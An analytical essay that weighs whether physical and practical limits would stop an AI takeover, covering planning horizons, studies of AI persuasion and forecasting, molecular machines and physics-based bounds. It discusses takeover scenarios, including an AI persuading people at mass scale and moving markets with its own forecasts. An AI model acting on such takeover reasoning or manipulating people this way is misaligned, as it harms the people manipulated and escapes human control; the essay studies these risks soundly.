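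On this view, AI will be most useful for work that people can judge soon after it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design, and less useful for deciding what a company should do over the next decade. People could therefore keep the long-term decisions for themselves and use AI for the rest. An AI that tried to take over would then face people who have their own AI engineers and security experts. Barak and Edelman expect that a firm run entirely by AI would have little advantage, if any, over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

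Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Swedish men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But in the same data, the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, so people who ran larger companies tended to score higher. The data also can't show what would happen far above the human range.

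Their other argument is that an AI rewarded in training only for completing a long plan would rarely get any reward to learn from. If each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI would complete a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. This is a real difficulty, but developers can also reward progress along the way, and METR's measurements show that the tasks AI can complete have been getting longer.

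Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that "superforecasters", the most accurate people in forecasting contests, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, a fivefold difference in range. This suggests that the benefits of skill at prediction last longer than a few weeks, though it doesn't show that an AI could extend the range another fivefold.

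One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage. An AI might also succeed without a detailed long-term plan if it were better than its opponents at each short task and adjusted as it went. Barak and Edelman can answer that people would have AI for the short tasks too, but this assumes that people's AIs would be about as capable and numerous as the hostile ones and would stay on the human side.

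### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim, that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. For instance, no forecaster can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. They thought people were already close to this limit at forecasting and persuasion, two tasks that matter for takeover scenarios.

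"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. An earlier study tested whether AI could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but the paper notes that people often give to charity anyway, so success would not show that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

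### What happened with persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, with almost 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something else, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

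The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It kept its advantage until the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, when it did no better than the coached debaters.

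The AIs seem to have won by supplying more information, not by understanding people more deeply. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed gives machines an important advantage in only a few real-world tasks.

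Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction is harder to judge, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test, and this one had even less money at stake than those they rejected. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than trained people at persuading someone to do something really harmful to themselves. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the reasoning behind the prediction, since they show that people were not close to the limit of how persuasive text can be.

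The AI's average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, in the conversations that the researchers could follow up five to ten months later, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, and with paid volunteers. A takeover that relied on persuasion would probably need repeated conversations, which an AI could easily supply. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one gigawatt could run a million copies, which could hold about 100 million 14-minute conversations a day, though finding that many people willing to talk would be much harder.

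### What happened with forecasting

*AI forecasting in 2026* warns that testing AI forecasters on past events can mislead, because the answers may leak into the AI's research. Live contests avoid this problem. In the spring of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points per question lower, a difference small enough to be chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had lost by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every individual AI.

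In September, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before. But Hindustan Times notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares recent results of this kind to exhibition matches.

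Other evidence puts AI close to the best human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the best AIs had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AIs with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts.

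On some questions, the test gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. This would be expected if the best forecasters were near a ceiling on accuracy, but it could also mean that market prices already reflect what those forecasters know.

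*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already falsified or about to be. The evidence doesn't yet show that their prediction about forecasting is false. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only roughly matched them. The next few contests should help test this, because the AIs' scores will stop rising soon if people really are near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

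AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become vastly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting. It compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck. A superintelligence's inability to reliably beat a child at Candy Land would give people little reassurance about an AI takeover.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which most forecasting contests don't measure. Someone choosing between two actions needs to know what would happen after each, not just what is likely to happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, AIs did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

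Still, an AI that only matched the best human forecasters would be useful to anyone making plans. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. An AI could compare thousands of plans in the time a human team took to assess one, but it could not predict events that the best human forecasters can't foresee.

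### Molecular machines and what physics permits

Some takeover scenarios give the AI a technology that doesn't exist yet. The best-known example is machines the size of large molecules. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). These machines would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place for a chemical bond to form. An AI that had them might no longer need human workers and factories.

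To make anything large, the machines would have to work in enormous numbers, which is why Drexler's early proposals had them build copies of themselves. A single machine that placed a billion atoms per second would take about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon. If it could copy itself, 60 doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ machines, which could assemble the same amount in less than a millisecond.

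Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that machines that build things by placing individual atoms could never work. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and he thought a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and not come off.

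Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In living cells, ribosomes build proteins by bringing the right molecules together in the right order, without controlling each atom separately. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water, where chemistry can't produce materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water, more like a tiny factory than a cell. Smalley replied that a mechanical arm could not guide the necessary reactions just by pushing molecules together.

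Smalley's argument about fingers does not prove that the machines are impossible, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions to build complicated things. Researchers have also used microscope tips to move single atoms, and even to bond a molecule to an atom. But neither example shows that a machine could make a wide range of materials quickly and with few errors. In 2006 a committee of the U.S. National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be, or which reactions they could perform.

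Drexler called his method "exploratory engineering". He checked designs against known physics without claiming that anyone had the tools to build them. If his calculations are right, the machines are physically possible, but building them may still take a long series of inventions. Forty years after his first book, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler.

An AI might shorten the path by designing better experiments and simulating some of them. Ajeya Cotra's forecast that superhuman AIs would develop such technology within a year or two is compatible with the laws of physics, and so is a forecast of several decades. A scenario in which an AI builds the machines within days rests on the stronger assumption that nearly every step works the first time with existing equipment. Scenarios that use only computers, robots and factories that people already know how to build don't depend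 on whether Drexler or Smalley was right.

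## The empirical premises between a limit and a conclusion about AI

Even if physics permits Drexler's molecular machines, we can't infer from that whether an AI could build them in a year or in a century. Most physical limits leave similar questions open. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists the speed of light, Landauer's limit, computational complexity and several other bounds on a superintelligence. It adds that these do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Getting from a limit to a prediction like these requires an empirical premise that links the two. The table gives the premise that people usually combine with each limit.

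| Law | What it bounds | Linking premise | Evidence for the premise | Is that evidence a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum speed limit | Operations per second for a given energy | Engineers can use most of a machine's energy for computing | None | There is no evidence to classify |
| Landauer's principle | Bits erased per joule | AI needs about as much computation as a brain | Counts of signals between neurons | Yes, with brains |
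| Speed of light | Delay across a machine | Distant parts of a system must exchange signals often | Timing in brains; measurements of AI training | Yes for minds, no for training runs |
| Sunlight and the Earth's heat balance | Power | AI's power use keeps doubling | Growth in recent years | Yes, with the recent past |
| Complexity theory | Steps in the worst case | AI must solve the hard cases exactly | Chemistry, for AI research; failed attacks, for ciphers | Yes for AI research, no for ciphers |
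| Theorems about learning | Time to learn every possible pattern | Human behaviour is one of the hard patterns | None | There is no evidence to classify |
| Chaos | How far ahead a forecast works | The AI's plan needs a forecast it can't update | Weather data; recordings of neurons and seizures | No for weather; for people, partly with seizures |
| Data-processing inequality | What existing data can reveal | The AI can't quickly get better data | How long experiments have taken | Yes, with past science |

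The laws in the first column are mostly well established, although nobody has proved P ≠ NP. The premises are much less well supported, and only those about ciphers, weather and training runs have direct evidence.

Combining two laws doesn't supply the empirical premise needed for a conclusion about AI. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth about arithmetic. Ganguly doesn't claim a new bound in either area, but connects both to the trouble AI has with long chains of reasoning. To show that they cause this trouble, he would have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as poor training.

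### How much computation an ability needs

Estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs usually start with the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, almost reaches that speed. Like Carlsmith, he counts the signals that cross synapses, but he thinks Carlsmith's upper figure is ten times too high. A commenter objected that few synapses are active at any moment, and that chips handle such sparse activity very differently from brains.

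The computation needed for training is even harder to estimate. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training computation to the computation used in running the finished system is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models. He has no good explanation for this, though he doubts that the answer matters much for governing AI. Two forecasters who agreed on how much computation it takes to run a human-level AI could therefore disagree ten-million-fold about how much it takes to train one, which is more than the gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit.

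Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* recalls that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used comparisons with the brain to project human-level AI for about 2010. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used several comparisons with biology in a report for Open Philanthropy. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs does little to help estimate how much the other needs.

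### What more computation buys

Even if we knew how much compute an AI would have, we would still need to know what it could do with it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to answer this using METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also requires compute for experiments. Together with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the model implies that the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, each doubling of task length would take twice as long.

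This is better evidence than a comparison with brains, because it comes from AI itself. But it covers only a few years, and the physical limits are many orders of magnitude beyond the range it covers.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows how much depends on this premise. It asks when physical limits rule out a capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. In simplified form, the model is

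dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ,

where I is capability, φ is the rate at which the hardware processes information, and Φ(I) is how much capability each unit of processing adds at level I. Physics limits φ to some maximum c. If Φ(I) = I, capability grows exponentially at most. If Φ(I) = I², it could become infinite after a time of 1/(cI₀), where I₀ is the starting level, although the hardware never exceeds c. The physical limits exclude infinity only if the integral of 1/Φ(I) grows without bound as I increases. That is an assumption about AI research, and no law of physics supplies it.

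How much capability improves with more computing matters even if nobody expects infinite capability. Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing may bring only linear gains depends on this relationship, and Genewein and colleagues think nobody can give a definitive answer about it.

More ability also has to produce better results. Heninger and Johnson distinguish tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that no intelligence could do them well. Greater intelligence would barely improve results in either case, but most important tasks fall between these extremes.

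### Exact answers, closed systems and untested physics

Complexity arguments usually assume that an AI must solve a hard problem exactly. Delivery companies and biologists have done well with approximate solutions, so anyone making this argument has to name a goal for which a good approximation is useless. Breaking a cipher is such a goal, because a key with one wrong digit normally reveals nothing.

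Arguments from chaos and from scarce data assume instead that the AI can't act on the system it is studying. This assumption is false for the pinball machine with a camera and for the accelerator that found the Higgs boson. Whether an AI can act on the system depends on what robots and money it has and who is willing to help it, which vary from one situation to another.

Another premise is that known physics is complete wherever the argument applies it. Heninger and Johnson advise trusting a theory only under the conditions in which people have tested it. Physicists have tested Landauer's limit by erasing single bits at room temperature and measuring the heat. The physics of Lloyd's 600-million-degree fireball is less well tested, and that of his black hole even less so, because a full account of it would need a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. New physics could greatly change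 those distant limits without changing what anyone should expect from AI in the coming decades.

### The brain as existence proof and as yardstick

Most of the arguments in the table seem to rely on comparisons in their linking premise, even though the appeal of starting from physics was to avoid them. Whether this is a fault depends on what the comparison is used to prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy. One thing resembles another in certain respects and has some further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants, although these similarities had little to do with life. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John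 Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, so one has to examine the facts of each case.

Some claims about what is possible need no analogy. *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (Roca-Royes, 2023) starts from the principle that whatever has happened is possible. If one person has survived a six-hour cardiac arrest, surviving one is possible for that person. To conclude that you could survive one, you also need the premise that you resemble that person in the ways that matter.

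Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, illustrates the further step with horses. Joey has never jumped a 1.3-metre fence, but other horses of his breed and size have, so we can conclude that he could. We can't conclude that Joey, a stallion, could give birth to a foal because the mare Clover has. If no similar horse has ever cleared 2.55 metres, Wirling thinks we should stay agnostic about whether Joey could.

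The brain can serve in both ways. As an existence proof, it shows that a device can think at a human level on 20 watts. This holds even if brains and AI have nothing else in common. It refutes the claim that human-level thought must take a megawatt, and any supposed proof of impossibility that would also apply to brains. It doesn't show that a silicon chip could do the same on 20 watts, or when somebody will build one.

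Using the brain to estimate how much computation or energy an AI will need assumes that both get about the same amount of useful thinking from each operation or joule. There are obvious reasons to doubt this. Transistors switch about a million times faster than neurons fire, and evolution shaped the brain's wiring under constraints that no chip designer faces, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

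Forethought bases five of the 12 orders of magnitude in its software estimate on a comparison with the brain, assuming that GPT-6 would be as useful per operation as a brain. Cannell similarly relied on the brain in *Brain Efficiency*, where he argued that takeoff would be slower because the brain is close to its energy limits.

The comparison is easier to miss when an author presents it as a law. *Beyond the Ergodic Wall* (2026) proposes a "thermodynamic bound" that supposedly keeps AI agents behind "an immense energy wall". The bound is a ratio with dissipated energy as its denominator, and the paper asserts that this ratio is much higher for living tissue than for silicon. That may be true of present machines, but thermodynamics applies equally to both materials and gives no reason why silicon's ratio should stay lower.

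A conclusion drawn from a physical limit can also depend, less visibly, on a trend continuing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues from "first principles" that the Earth's limited capacity for heat will become the main bottleneck on AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. The physics is sound. At 50% growth a year, AI-focused data centres would, in about 27 years, release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. But that date depends on growth continuing, and shortages of chips, grid capacity or investment may stop it first.

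### When a bound is informative

A bound should change our expectations only if it rules out something we thought might happen. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has no idea how far effective compute will grow and spreads their credence (degree of belief) evenly from 0 to 40 orders of magnitude, and that AI becomes dangerous once growth passes 10. The chance of passing that threshold is then 75%, since 30 of the 40 orders of magnitude lie beyond it.

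If growth can't exceed 32 orders of magnitude, 22 of those 32 lie past the threshold, and the chance falls only to 69%. With a ceiling of 12, 2 of the 12 lie past the threshold, and the chance is 17%. The table shows the same calculation for each of Forethought's totals.

| Ceiling, in orders of magnitude | What it allows | Chance of passing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% |
| 32 | Software, chips and the Sun's whole output | 69% |
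| 23 | Software, chips and sunlight on Earth | 57% |
| 18 | Software and chips | 44% |
| 12 | Software only | 17% |

The calculation discards the outcomes above the ceiling and redistributes their probability among the rest. But suppose the original spread describes how far growth would go without a ceiling. Growth that would have reached 20 orders of magnitude then stops at 12, which is still past the threshold, so the chance stays at 75% in every row. A ceiling is certain to make people safer only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

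Effective compute could grow by ten orders of magnitude in about a decade if current trends continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three. Together these make effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two would yield only about 6.5 orders of magnitude in a decade.

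80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025) argues that spending and research effort can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. Progress would then slow unless AI could sustain it by itself. This limit is much less certain than Landauer's, but it concerns outcomes that people expect. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware" and recommends efficiency measures mainly for comparing systems on the same task.

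The test gives a similar result with published estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the software ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. A physical limit at 32 orders of magnitude doesn't narrow that range. Their estimate of the returns to research is so uncertain that, in the simple model described earlier, each doubling could take almost three times as long as the last or about 40% less time. Physics doesn't narrow this second range either, although the second range matters far more to the speed of a takeoff than the first.

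Some limits change what one might expect of a superintelligence. Someone who didn't know about chaos theory might expect it to forecast the weather on a given day next year, and someone who didn't know how many 256-bit keys there are might expect it to guess one.

### Two essays on universal limits

In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye collects more than a dozen limits, from P ≠ NP and the Bekenstein bound to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. He claims the limits are not specific to primate brains and that no amount of intelligence can overcome them. He attributes a fifth of the argument to the AI model Claude Opus 5.

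Most of the laws he cites are real, but he leaves out several of the premises his conclusions need. He cites a theorem that almost all strings of digits are incompressible, meaning that they have no description shorter than themselves. Fewer than one string of 0s and 1s in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. He infers that history, turbulence and ecology mostly have to be recorded fact by fact. But the theorem is about all possible strings, and our records of the world are not a random sample of them. Heninger and Johnson mention turbulence as a case where useful patterns remain, because physicists can predict how a fluid's energy divides between large and small eddies.

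Raye also calls Landauer's limit "severe", even though chips are still millions of times above it. His argument about data is better. Some causes can't be identified by observation alone, so an AI with access only to humanity's existing data would eventually stop learning. But, as he says, it could keep learning if it ran experiments.

The essay also uses analogy. In a footnote, Raye writes that the evidence increasingly shows human brains converging on physical limits, a stronger form of Cannell's disputed claim. He also concedes near the end that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge". His limits rule out omniscience, which hardly any account of dangerous AI requires.

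*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would find every shortcut that exists but could not create one where none exists, and often could not tell in advance which case it faced. It sorts unanswered questions by what they lack: a good idea, computing power or equipment, data, agreement about values, or any method faster than letting events unfold. The essay acknowledges that the relevant theorems concern the worst case and are "not about your case", so they do not rule out that every real-world problem is tractable.

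The essay draws its evidence from medicine and chess. Only about 600 of some 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment. In chess, a neural network with 270 million parameters was trained to judge positions using a leading program's evaluations. It plays fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it is still weaker than that program. The essay takes this as a sign that nothing can fully replace searching through the moves.

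That may be right about chess, but machines can search when they need to, and chess programs have beaten every human that way for years. The medical figures show what people have managed so far. Inferring that a superintelligence would also fail requires assuming that it shares whatever limitations held human researchers back, and the essay grants that much of the shortfall is ordinary unfinished science. By Wirling's standard, we should stay agnostic about whether a superintelligence would fail, just as we should about whether a horse can clear a fence higher than any similar horse has tried.

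Another barrier, according to the essay, is that predictions can change what they predict, as when a published forecast moves a market. This does make questions about the future harder to answer correctly, but an AI that wanted the market to move could use the effect to move it.
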